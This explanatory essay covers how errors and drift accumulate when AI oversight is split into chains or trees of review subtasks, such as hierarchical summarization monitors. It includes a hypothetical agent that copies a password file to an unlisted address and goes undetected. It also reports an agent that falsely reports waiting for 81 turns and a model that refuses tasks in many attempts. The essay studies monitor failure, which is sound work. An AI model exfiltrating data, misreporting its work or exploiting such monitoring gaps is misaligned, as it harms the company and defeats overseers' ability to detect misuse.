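# Error accumulation and drift when AI oversight is split into chains of subtasks

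## How a large review is split into small ones

Scalable oversight aims to supervise AI work that is too long or too hard for a person to check unaided. One family of methods relies on task decomposition, which means splitting the checking into subtasks, and splitting those again, until each is small enough for one person or one call to a language model. Reviewers then merge the answers in stages until an evaluator has a single short report to read. The evaluator has usually seen none of the original material, so the verdict depends on what the reviewers kept, altered or dropped.

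*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists some reasons why people fail to judge AI work directly. The subject may be extremely technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a corporate network. The effects may also be delayed, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls tasks "beyond human scale" when a single person can neither perform them nor understand them well enough to judge someone else's performance.

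Length alone can be enough reason to split a review. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, produced them by having nine models attempt 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each. The staff read a sample by hand and ran automatic searches on the rest. They found that one model had refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, which they could not have learned from its success rate alone.

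Mathematicians met the same problem in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in one day. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), a polemic against the release, argues that human attention is the scarce resource in vetting proofs. Computers can do part of the reading. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians cared about. The record of the work behind a result can also be far longer than the result. OpenAI's agents exchanged about 4.9 million messages while working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI发布722篇AI数学手稿，成果与验证引发数学界质疑* (2026), a Chinese news report. Reading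 them at ten seconds each would take a person more than 13,000 hours.

Most AI work can't be checked by machine the way a Lean proof can, and decomposition is supposed to help people check it. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Amodei name two assumptions behind this approach. The first is that a person who cannot judge a whole task can still identify its smaller parts. The second is that a person can do the smallest parts, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious. Their example is defending a computer network, which a person might split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Without the last subtask, nobody would look for an attack that uses both.

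### Three proposals

Iterated amplification is a training method in which a person splits a hard question into subquestions, several copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answers directly, and the improved model answers the subquestions in the next round. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy computing problems, with a fixed algorithm in place of the person, so the experiments could not show whether people can split up real tasks. The model learned almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. But the combined answers were slightly less accurate than the model's answers to the subquestions, because each combined answer depends on several subquestions being answered correctly.

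Recursive reward modelling applies the idea to evaluation. In ordinary reward modelling, a user rates what an AI agent produces, a separate model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent learns to produce work with high predicted ratings. In the recursive version, agents already trained this way on easier tasks help the user evaluate the work. To rate a machine-written fantasy novel, for example, the user might rely on one helper's plot summary and another's account of how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues warn that the split must cover every aspect of the work, since the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. They leave open whether the helpers' mistakes cause larger mistakes in the next agent or whether developers can set up the training so that small mistakes shrink.

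Factored cognition is the more basic question of whether people can solve hard problems by combining small contributions from workers who do not know the big picture. The research nonprofit Ought studied it with human participants in mind. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which one person has 15 minutes and 100 equally capable assistants, who also have 15 minutes each. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the person has 10,100 helpers, none of whom spends more than 15 minutes on the problem. In a 2018 talk for Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller described each worker as having an isolated workspace, where they see a question and the answers to their subquestions but nothing else of the project. The one exception he allowed was that a question may contain a pointer, a reference that the worker can follow into a larger document and so possibly back to the source.

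### Trees, chains and local checks

Repeated splitting produces a task tree. Each subtask is a node, where one person or one model call does the work. The leaves are the nodes where reviewers read the source material, and the root is the node that produces the final answer. Depth is the number of steps from a node to the root. The root therefore has depth 0, as in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). Branching is the number of reports a reviewer merges at one node. A handoff occurs when one node's output passes to the next node, where the reviewer may see nothing else.

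In a chain, every step has one input. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a scheme of this kind called iteration, in which each worker reads the previous worker's notes, continues the work for 15 minutes and leaves notes for the next worker. The workers also see the original question each time, but in a stricter chain they would see only the notes. In a tree, which Ought builds by what it calls recursion, a worker can use many inputs at once.

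Chains and trees lose information in different ways. One careless worker in a chain can spoil everything that comes after, whereas a careless reviewer at a leaf of a tree spoils only one small piece of the source. But each merge in a tree involves choosing what to keep, so a detail that would have survived on its own may be dropped for something more striking in a neighbouring report. Any single route from a leaf to the root is still a chain, so findings about chains partly apply to trees.

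A local check compares a node's output with that node's own input, without the original source. It takes little effort because the checker never has to read more than the reviewer did. Wu and colleagues had people grade machine-written book summaries this way. But if a detail has already been lost lower in the tree, a merged report without it will pass. Ought raised the same worry about large trees, that each worker may take only steps that look sensible locally and the whole may still go wrong without anyone noticing.

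### Three kinds of error

An omission leaves out something in the input that matters for the judgment. A distortion includes something from the input but changes it, for example by turning "possibly" into a plain statement or by getting a number wrong. An invention adds something that has no basis in the input. Every summary leaves something out, so a missing detail counts as an omission only if it matters, and two careful reviewers can disagree about whether it does.

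Evaluators often group errors in summaries under only two headings, completeness, which means the absence of omissions, and accuracy, which means the absence of both distortion and invention. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's staff used these headings to test a small tree of summaries that the company uses to look for misuse of its models. A model first summarizes each interaction and then summarizes those summaries, typically for one user at a time. The second stage exists because some harms show up only in bulk. For example, a request to click a button may be part of a software test or of a scheme to defraud advertisers. Staff compared single-interaction summaries with the original interactions and rated 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful.

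Distorted and invented claims take different work to check. A checker can correct a distorted claim by finding the passage it came from. An invented claim has no such passage, so the checker may have to search the whole source to refute it. Omissions are even harder to catch for someone who has only the report, because it contains no claim to look up. Sumers and colleagues found the upper-level summaries harder to assess than the individual ones. When their reviewers agreed that a summary pointed to misuse, they went back to the interactions it cited and to a random sample of others. A summary that left out the harmful interaction entirely would not have prompted that check.

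Drift is the difference between the claims in a report and the claims that the original source supports. All three kinds of error contribute to it, and it accumulates over several handoffs. A reviewer can be faithful to the reports they receive and still pass on a badly drifted account, because the drift happened earlier.

### A log of 1,000 passages

The example used throughout is an AI agent that has spent some weeks maintaining a company's computers and has left a log of a million words. The company wants to know whether the agent did anything it should not have. At 240 words a minute, one person would need about 70 hours to read the log, and would have to still remember the earliest entries when reading the last ones.

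The company cuts the log into 1,000 passages of 1,000 words and gives each passage to one reviewer, who writes a 100-word report. A reviewer at the next level reads ten of these reports, also 1,000 words in total, and merges them into one 100-word report. The company repeats this until a single verdict remains.

| Depth | Nodes | What each reviewer reads | Passages behind each report |
|---|---|---|---|
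| 3 (leaves) | 1,000 | one passage of the log | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | ten reports on single passages | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | ten merged reports | 100 |
| 0 (root) | 1 | ten merged reports | 1,000 |

With ten branches at each split, the tree has 1,111 nodes. The reviewers read 1.11 million words in total, only 11% more than the log itself, and none of them reads for much more than four minutes. Each reviewer shortens the material tenfold, and any detail must pass through four nodes to reach the verdict, which is therefore one ten-thousandth the length of the log.

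Suppose passage 437 shows that one night the agent copied a file of passwords to an address that is not on the company's list and recorded no reason. This should change the verdict. The reviewer of that passage reports that the agent copied a password file to an unlisted address. The next reviewer, who covers passages 431 to 440, writes that backups ran normally and that one file went to an unlisted address. The reviewer for passages 401 to 500 writes that "file transfers were routine, with one minor irregularity". The reviewer at the root has ten reports of this sort and concludes that nothing in the log suggests misuse.

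A lenient local check might pass each of these steps, even though the final verdict is wrong when compared with passage 437. The first merge dropped the word "password", which is an omission. The next turned an unlisted address into a minor irregularity, which is a distortion. After both errors, the reviewer at the root had little reason to stop.

The other 1,107 nodes never handle the event, so even flawless work by their reviewers would not improve the outcome. If one of the four reviewers on the route loses the event, the company gets the wrong answer even though 1,110 of the 1,111 reviewers, more than 99.9%, did their work properly. An evaluator therefore learns little about how the tree handles rare events from the average quality score of individual reports.

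The example borrows some simplifications from Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*: the reviewers are well motivated, have little time each, and share the same background knowledge. Nobody is hiding anything, so any errors are honest mistakes. The example also favors decomposition in one respect, because the whole event appears in a single passage. If the evidence were spread across fifty passages and each looked harmless on its own, the reviewers at the leaves would have nothing to report.

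Psychologists use transmission chain experiments to study something close to the route from passage 437 to the verdict. The first participant reads a text or looks at a picture and then reproduces it. Each later participant receives only the previous reproduction and makes another from it. The experimenter keeps the original and can compare every version with it, which an evaluator with only a final report cannot do. Such experiments may therefore indicate which details tend to disappear over several handoffs and what replaces them. The similarity is only partial, because participants often work from memory, without having to reach a verdict or merge other reports.

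## How errors grow with the number of steps

Suppose that each step in a chain fails with the same small probability e, that steps fail independently, and that a single failure spoils the result. All n steps then succeed with probability (1 − e)^n, which halves about every 0.69/e steps. With a failure rate of 1% per step, the chance of success falls to 50% after about 70 steps. With a rate of 0.1%, it takes about 700.

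Critics of language models often use this formula to argue that if every token (a word or part of a word) a model writes has some chance of derailing the text, long texts are almost bound to go wrong, since the model writes one token at a time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, attributes the best-known version of this argument to a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The same arithmetic applies to a tree of reviewers, with nodes in place of tokens.

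### Which steps count

If each of the 1,111 nodes in the company's tree fails 0.1% of the time, the chance that none of them fails is 0.999^1,111, or about 33%. To raise that chance to 90%, each node would have to fail less than once in 10,000 reports. But the copied password file in passage 437 passes through only four nodes, so at the 0.1% failure rate it would reach the verdict with probability 0.999^4, or 99.6%.

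The relevant figure depends on what the company wants. An accurate record of everything the agent did requires all 1,111 nodes to work, but only four have to work for the company to learn about the password file. The 99.6% is probably too high, though, because the 0.1% error rate is an average over all kinds of material. A reviewer who handles routine backups almost perfectly may fail to report an unusual event much more often. If each of the four reviewers had a 10% chance of failing to report the file, the verdict would mention it 66% of the time. With a 20% chance, that falls to 41%.

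False alarms depend on the number of nodes in the whole tree. An omission hides the password file only if it happens on the file's route to the verdict, but a reviewer can invent a suspicious event at any leaf. If one leaf report in 1,000 contains an invented event, the chance of at least one in the whole log is 63%, though each would have to get through three merges to reach the verdict. A log ten times longer would produce about ten times as many invented events but add only one node to a real event's route.

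### The formula for a tree

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a version for trees that separates reading from merging. Let p be the probability that a leaf report is right, c the probability that a merge is right when all its inputs are right, and b the branching. Write r(d) for the probability that a node and everything beneath it are right, where d is the number of levels beneath it. (This d counts upward from the leaves, so the company's root has d = 3.) A leaf has nothing beneath it, which gives r(0) = p. Any other node needs its own merge to succeed and all b of its inputs to be right:

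r(d) = c × r(d − 1)^b

Take a small tree in which reviewers merge four leaf reports in pairs and then merge the two results. Let p be 0.95 and c be 0.98. Each pair comes out right with probability r(1) = 0.98 × 0.95² = 0.8845, and the final report with probability r(2) = 0.98 × 0.8845² = 0.767. Substituting the first equation into the second gives r(2) = c³p⁴, one factor for each of the three merges and four leaves. The general solution also just counts nodes:

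r(d) = c^((b^d − 1)/(b − 1)) × p^(b^d)

For the company's tree this is c^111 × p^1,000. Since there are nine times as many leaves as merges, careless leaf reviewers do far more damage to the overall record than careless merge reviewers. With a failure rate of 0.1% at the leaves and 1% at the merges, everything is right 12% of the time. Swapping the two rates lowers this to 0.004%. For the password file, careless merges do more damage because its route has one leaf and three merges. It gets through 96.9% of the time when the merges have the 1% failure rate and 98.7% when the leaves do.

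In Aksu's own, bleaker example, each merge combines three branches, leaves are right 55% of the time, and merges are right 90% of the time. The whole is then right 15% of the time after one level of merging, 0.3% after two, and less than once in ten million after three. Aksu calls this decline doubly exponential in depth, but each added level also multiplies the amount of source material by the number of branches, so the decline is only exponential in the length of the source. Aksu proposes verifying every node's output before it moves up, which works only as well as the verifier does.

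The company could also change the shape of the tree. If its reviewers merged reports in pairs rather than tens, a log of 1,024 passages would need 1,023 merges, and each passage would have a route of 11 nodes. A detail with a 5% chance of getting lost at each node would reach the verdict 57% of the time, compared with 81% for a route of four. But a reviewer merging two reports has less to overlook than one merging ten, so the loss at each node would presumably be smaller. The formula doesn't predict how much smaller, because it takes the failure rate as given.

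### Shared causes and harmless errors

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that no later step repairs an earlier error, and that every error matters. Miranda also lists a constant error rate as an assumption, which the tree version already relaxes by letting leaves and merges have different error rates.

The assumption that steps fail independently matters much more for large trees than for short routes. Aksu gives limits that hold without it. A chain can be no more reliable than its weakest step, and its chance of failure can be no larger than the sum of its steps' chances of failure. Four nodes that each fail 10% of the time therefore deliver a detail between 60% and 90% of the time, or 66% of the time if they fail independently. For 1,111 nodes that each fail 0.1% of the time, the limits are 0% and 99.9%, so the earlier figure of 33% depends almost entirely on the assumption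 of independence.

Independence is also doubtful when copies of one language model do all the work. If they all misread an instruction in the same way, hundreds of reports may be wrong together. For a given failure rate, this clustering produces more trees with no errors and more trees with many.

The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that every error matters. A reviewer who dates a backup to Tuesday instead of Wednesday has made an error, but it doesn't affect the verdict on the agent. If only one error in twenty could change the verdict, the company's tree would be free of serious errors 95% of the time rather than 33%. But reviewers cannot always tell which details matter. For example, the address a file was sent to may affect the verdict only in passage 437 out of 1,000.

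### Errors that later steps repair

Miranda compares the formula with an alternative in which a step can also correct an earlier error. If the probability of such a repair is q, the chance that the result is right levels off at q/(q + e), where new errors and repairs balance. With an error rate of 1% and a repair rate of 10%, it levels off at 91%. Even with a repair rate of only 1%, the result is right 57% of the time after 100 steps, compared with 37% without repairs. Miranda proposes testing which curve better fits language models that work with a strict checker, such as Lean's proof checker. When the checker rejects a step, the model can go back and try again.

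A model can sometimes repair errors when it merges partial answers. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) had the language model Llama 3 70B split puzzles into subproblems, solve them and merge the answers. The merging instructions allowed it to fix any mistakes it found in the partial answers. Sometimes the model had failed to pass data from one subproblem to another, so it had to reverse a list, for example, without being given the list. When it recognized the resulting answer as a mistake during merging, it ignored the partial answers and solved the parent problem directly.

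It could do this because the merging step included the parent problem, with all its data. A reviewer in the company's tree has only ten short reports, and might notice that two of them contradict each other, but cannot restore the word "password" once it is missing from the reports. Ought's pointers back to the source would make such repairs possible.

Even in these puzzles, errors in the partial answers often carried over into the merged ones. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also derived two conditions that decomposition must meet to beat a direct attempt when merging corrects no errors. Splitting and merging must together be more reliable than solving the whole problem at once, and each part must be easier than the whole. In one puzzle, the model had to pick a letter from every word in a list and join the letters. Decomposition only began to help somewhere between 20 and 50 words when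 the model had seen worked examples of that puzzle, and between 10 and 20 words when it had seen only examples of other tasks.

A reviewer may also have the evidence needed to fix an error and not use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They had a language model read each run in full and mark where the error that led to the failure first entered. The median point was 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, some message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

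Wang and colleagues chose only failed runs, which leaves out every case where agents caught a mistake and went on to succeed. Their figures therefore can't be used to estimate the repair rate q, but they suggest that showing an agent contradictory evidence is not enough to make it reconsider.

### Twenty edits to one document

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark from April 2026, lets us compare the formula with real errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each editing task came with a second instruction to undo it, so a model that made no errors would end up with the original document. For example, one task was to split an organization's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and its reverse was to merge the files back into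 one ledger in date order.

Ten such pairs gave 20 successive edits. The model made each edit in a fresh session, where it saw the current documents, the instruction and some related documents it did not need, but nothing from earlier sessions. After every pair, a program written for that type of document compared the result with the original and scored it from 0 to 100. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams in a recipe would lower the score a lot, but shuffling the list of ingredients would not.

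Averaged over all 19 models, half the content was damaged or missing after 20 edits. The three best models lost 25% on average. The formula can forecast each model's score if every pair of edits is assumed to preserve the same share of the remaining content. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 after the first pair, which gives a forecast of 100 × 0.943^10, or about 56, after ten pairs, but its actual score was 71.5.

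| Model | Score after 2 edits | Forecast after 20 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |

All five models did better than forecast, by between 7 points (GPT 5) and 25 points (Kimi K2.5). These two had almost the same first score but ended 16 points apart. A short trial is therefore a poor way to predict how models will perform on a long chain, or even how they will rank.

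### Why the losses slow down

Losses can slow down without the models repairing any of their earlier errors if some documents are more fragile than others. Suppose that a third of the documents lose 17.1% of their remaining content with every pair of edits and the rest lose nothing. The average score would be 94.3 after two edits, 79.7 after ten and 71.8 after 20. GPT 5.4's actual scores were 94.3, 79.4 and 71.5. In this example, the decline slows because the fragile documents lose most of their content early on and have less left to lose in later edits.

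The real documents did not divide so neatly, but results differed widely between fields. Python code was the only field in which most models (17 of 19) kept at least 98% of the content through 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, did so in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on repetitive and highly structured documents than on ordinary prose, which is discouraging for a tree of reviewers who pass prose reports to each other.

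Repeating tasks also slowed the losses. Most of the document sets had fewer than ten editing tasks, so Laban and colleagues used some tasks more than once. In a separate comparison on a smaller set of documents, GPT 5.4 scored about 87 after doing and undoing a single task ten times, and 66.9 with varied tasks on the same documents. Each new kind of edit seems to introduce its own errors, while repeating an edit soon stops doing much further harm. Reviewers in a tree face new material at every merge, so the varied tasks are probably the better comparison.

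GPT 5.4 also seems to have repaired some errors. On average, the drops in its score during a run added up to 32.7 points, but its final score was only 28.5 points below 100, so the score must also have risen by about 4 points. That is about an eighth of what the model lost, and some of the rise may be luck or noise in the scoring.

Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits for a few models by repeating the tasks. GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 edits to 58.7 after 100. The formula gives about 5, so constant decay describes the results very poorly over this many edits. The score kept falling, by 13.5 points between edits 10 and 50 and by another 7.5 between edits 50 and 100, whereas it would have levelled off if a fixed share of documents were immune to damage.

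### A few large failures

In individual runs, the damage was less gradual than the averages suggest. A model would return the documents almost perfectly several times and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair of edits. Laban and colleagues called any drop of at least 10 points a critical failure. These failures accounted for 81% of the total damage for GPT 5.4 and a larger share for the other models. Better models had critical failures later and less often, but they were no better at avoiding small errors.

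The formula is better suited to critical failures than to average scores because it describes events that either happen or don't. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in the first pair of edits in 13.9% of its runs. At that rate, 78% of runs should have had at least one after ten pairs, but only 55% did. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the formula predicts 49%, and the actual figure was 38%. The formula again predicts worse results than the models got, though the gap is smaller than for average scores over 100 edits. Differences between documents could explain this gap too.

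Rare large failures are hard for overseers to catch with spot checks. An evaluator who checks a few nodes in the company's tree will probably find good work, even if one reviewer elsewhere has garbled a whole report.

### Larger documents and altered content

Scores fell further on longer documents. In five fields, Laban and colleagues prepared versions of the same document from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens long and gave GPT 5.4 the same tasks on each. The shortest versions scored 97.3 after two edits and the longest 90.1. After 20 edits the scores were 91.4 and 59.9, so the gap had grown from about 7 points to more than 31. Laban and colleagues describe length and the number of edits as compounding each other. Under the simple formula, constant decay from the two-edit scores would also have widened the gap, to about 41 points.

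This supports one of the main reasons for decomposition, which is that people and models make fewer errors on small pieces. It also shows that the company loses accuracy when it makes the pieces larger to reduce the number of merges. Irrelevant material had a similar effect. Without irrelevant documents, GPT 5.4 scored only 0.4 points higher after two edits but 6.3 points higher after 20.

In single pairs of edits by GPT 5.2, tasks that involved splitting and merging documents scored slightly below average. Average scores also fell as tasks combined more operations, from 94.0% for one operation to 82.6% for five. This result is relevant to trees, even though the benchmark contains no summaries, because a merging reviewer has to select, compare, condense and judge in a single step.

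Laban and colleagues also divided the damage into deletion and corruption. In 38 of the fields, they could count elements such as the ingredients in a recipe or the entries in a ledger. They counted missing elements as deletion and attributed the rest of the lost score to corruption. Deletion made up 70–73% of the damage for two of the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. A second analysis, based on labels for individual failures, found a smaller difference between models, with deletion making up 28–43%.

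Corruption here includes both distorted and invented content. As models improve, then, a larger share of their remaining errors is content that is present but wrong. Deletions may be easier to notice in an edited document because they make it shorter. Length doesn't help reveal them in a tree of summaries, since every report is supposed to be much shorter than what the reviewer read.

### How far the results carry over

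In the benchmark, no one checked the models' results between edits. Laban and colleagues found that giving four of the models basic tools for handling files and running code lowered their scores after 20 edits by an average of 6 points. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up to the paper, calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that these tools were much simpler than those in commercial products. Such products can add verification between steps, which might reduce the damage.

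The absolute scores are also likely to be out of date. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5. If models have kept improving at a similar pace, current ones will lose much less. The findings about the shape of the decline may last longer, because they held for both weak and strong models.

Two later benchmarks with other tasks suggest that agents still struggled with long sequences of edits in 2026. *DocOps* (July 2026) reports that agents often made locally plausible edits but lost track of the document as a whole, such as the order of its pages or the contents of hidden sheets. In *WordEval* (November 2026), even the strongest of eight agent systems scored lower when coordinating several edits in a Word document than when making single ones.

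### When one mistake leads to another

Every edit in DELEGATE-52 started in a fresh session, so a model had no record of its own earlier mistakes. An early error could affect later work only through the documents, and sometimes it did. Laban and colleagues had a language model classify a sample of the edits. In the sampled edits from the worst pairs, which scored below 20, it classified 8% of the instructions as impossible to carry out. Earlier edits had destroyed the parts of the document that those instructions referred to. In such cases the errors are not independent, because one failure makes the next almost certain.

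An agent that works in one long session also keeps its mistakes in its context, the text a language model reads before deciding what to do next. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two observations in its context showed what had gone wrong, but the agent had already concluded that it had asked the right person and never checked.

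Clearing the context would not always help. Wang and colleagues estimated that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 runs the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. These results show that mistakes persist and that agents build on them, but not whether seeing past mistakes makes a model more careless about unrelated matters, which would raise e as the chain grows. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that plants errors in one copy's context, leaves another copy's context clean, and gives both the same next step.

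Decomposition limits which errors can spread this way. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, trained models to hand subtasks to fresh copies of themselves. Each copy works in its own context and returns only its final answer, so its false starts do not enter the parent's context. The models became more accurate on long logic problems and on a miniature version of the board game Go. Yang and colleagues designed the method to keep each context short, so the improvement may come from shorter contexts rather than from protection against past mistakes.

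When the returned answer is wrong, the isolation can make the error harder to catch, because the parent doesn't see the reasoning that might have exposed it. Similarly, the reviewer for passages 401 to 500 receives "one file went to an unlisted address" without the log entry that named the file.

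## Which details survive repeated retelling

The calculations so far don't show which details a reviewer is likely to lose. Psychologists have studied a similar question since Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932). In his method, serial reproduction, one person read a story and later wrote it out from memory, then the next person did the same with that version. Bartlett explains in *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a reprinted chapter of the book, that he wanted to study the combined effect of changes that many people make, as when a rumour passes through a group.

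Bartlett's best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that his English participants found strange. Two young men go out to hunt seals. One of them joins a war party in a canoe, learns that his companions are ghosts, and dies the next morning. When Bartlett asked the same person to recall the story several times, seal hunting became fishing, canoes became boats, and names changed before they disappeared, according to LibreTexts' *Sir Frederick Bartlett's studies*. Participants also reordered events, added causal links they felt were missing, and left out what did not fit their expectations. *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, a later study of story recall, notes that the same pattern appeared when Bartlett passed the story from person to person.

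Bartlett used folk stories partly because they often contain features that change a lot as they pass between groups, according to his own account, which Ost and Costall quote in *Misremembering Bartlett*. They argue that Bartlett and the textbook writers who followed him overstated how unreliable memory is. On their reading of his theory, people transform material that only partly fits what they already know, but pass on familiar material with little change. Even strange details sometimes last, and one participant could still recall two of the story's proper names after ten years. In the company's log, the nightly backups are the familiar material, and the copied password file is closer to the strange details, like the story's ghosts.

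Familiarity seems to matter even for single words. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, passed spoken sentences along chains of listeners online. Statistical models of English, which estimate how likely each word is in its context, helped predict which words listeners would lose or change.

Material also loses more detail when it passes from person to person than when one person recalls it repeatedly. *Bartlett revisited* compares the two using word lists. People who recalled the same list several times did about equally well each time, but recall fell markedly when each person passed the list on to another. Someone repeating a list can draw on their memory of the original, while the next person in a chain has only the previous person's version.

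In *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, stories retold along chains of people stayed about as surprising as the originals, even where the facts had changed. If reviewers behave the same way, an evaluator might at least learn that something odd happened and have a reason to go back to the log. But those participants were retelling a single story. A reviewer who has to summarize one odd report along with nine dull ones may not convey that anything odd happened.

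### Specific actions become general ones

Retelling also tends to replace specific actions with general descriptions. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, a review of research on cultural change, describes an experiment in which Alex Mesoudi and Andrew Whiten gave people accounts of everyday events, such as a visit to a restaurant, and passed each person's recall to the next. The original account listed small actions, such as opening the door and taking a seat. Along the chain, these became entering the restaurant and then going to a restaurant, a goal the original never stated. Different participants independently made much the same change because they all knew what a restaurant visit involves.

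Replacing a specific statement with a more general one loses very little if the event was ordinary. Anyone who hears that a man went to a restaurant will assume he opened a door. If he had climbed in through the kitchen window, the general statement would still be true, but nobody would guess how he got in. Similarly, "the agent ran the nightly backup" lets a reader infer that the agent copied some files, but not that one copy went to an unlisted address. Checking each step separately is poorly suited to catching this kind of omission, because each general statement follows from the more specific one before it.

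### Details that seem to have no purpose

An experiment with children suggests that whether a detail survives also depends on whether the copier can see what it is for. *Copying fidelity of functional and non-functional features in ni-Vanuatu children* (Sibilsky, Colleran and colleagues, 2023) describes chains of five or six children who built marble runs in five communities in Vanuatu. The first child in each chain saw an eight-block run made by the experimenters, and each later child normally saw the previous child's run. An experimenter rolled a marble down the run, handed over a set of blocks and asked the child to build a run, without pressing for either an exact copy or something new. The shapes of the blocks affected whether the marble would roll, but their colors did not.

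On average, a shape from the original run had a 63% chance of surviving to the end of the chain, and a color had a 9% chance. These estimates come from a statistical model and varied widely across communities and conditions, from 44% to 81% for shapes and from 1% to 41% for colors. The gap was much smaller at any single step, where children matched an average of 84% of the shapes and 57% of the colors in the run in front of them.

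If those single-step rates had applied throughout, only 35% of the shapes and 3% of the colors would have been left after six steps. More of both survived, partly because children later in a chain copied more faithfully. The single-step rates also include blocks that earlier children had introduced, so they don't measure the same thing as survival over six steps.

Sibilsky and colleagues suggest that the children copied shapes because they wanted a working run and found the task difficult, while they could see that color made no difference to the marble. Even a child who ignored the model might have picked some of the right shapes, because only some shapes make a working run.

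A reviewer who merges ten reports may drop a detail because its importance depends on information the reviewer doesn't have. For example, the address in passage 437 might matter only because the company keeps a list of approved addresses. A reviewer who has never seen the list has little reason to keep the address, and leaving it out looks like good editing. The same is true if the address is suspicious only in combination with something in passage 812, which a different reviewer handles. The company could tell its reviewers what to look for only if it knew in advance which details might matter.

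The comparison is loose because nobody had asked the children to preserve the colors. Some could also see that the previous child was watching, but this had no consistent effect. In one community, a color had about a 60% chance of lasting three steps with an observer and 10% without, but in two others an observer made no difference.

### A hundred handoffs between language models

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran transmission chains with a language model in place of people. They ran 100 separate chains for each text, and in each chain Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash relayed the text 100 times. Every step was a fresh call to the model, which saw only the previous version and a fixed instruction to share the important parts of the information with the next AI agent. At the end of each chain, they added a recovery step, telling the model to share the information with a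 human reader instead.

In their first study, Ghafouri and Ferrara used an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries for $4.7 million. The article includes the council's vote, a timetable, polling figures, an estimate of new jobs, and the objections of a councilman who expects delays and higher costs. The researchers tracked 26 details, including names, dates, quotations, claims (such as the councilman's view that the timetable was unrealistic) and hedges (expressions of doubt or caution, such as "likely to increase").

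On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. The chains lost about two-thirds of them in the first 20 steps and then held steady at around nine. If the chains had kept losing the same share of their remaining details every 20 steps, about 0.1 would have been left after 100 steps, so the model must have been much more likely to drop some details than others. The half-life in the table is the number of steps it took for a detail's chance of survival to fall to 50%.

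| Kind of detail | Surviving after 100 steps | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | over 100 |
| Organization | 50% | over 100 |
| Dates | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Vote count | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Claims and hedges | under 25% | 1 |

The city was the only place name in the article and the subject of the whole story, so its perfect record may not extend to other place names. The short half-lives are more worrying for the company, because at these rates its reports would lose most of their hedges after passing through only four nodes. If a hedge is lost but the statement it qualified survives, the evaluator receives a guess stated as fact.

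By the end, the texts were only about 50 words long, but they still scored about 0.78 for similarity in meaning to the original, on a scale where identical texts score 1. An evaluator who relied on such a score would know that the report was still about the libraries, but would not know that two-thirds of the tracked details were missing.

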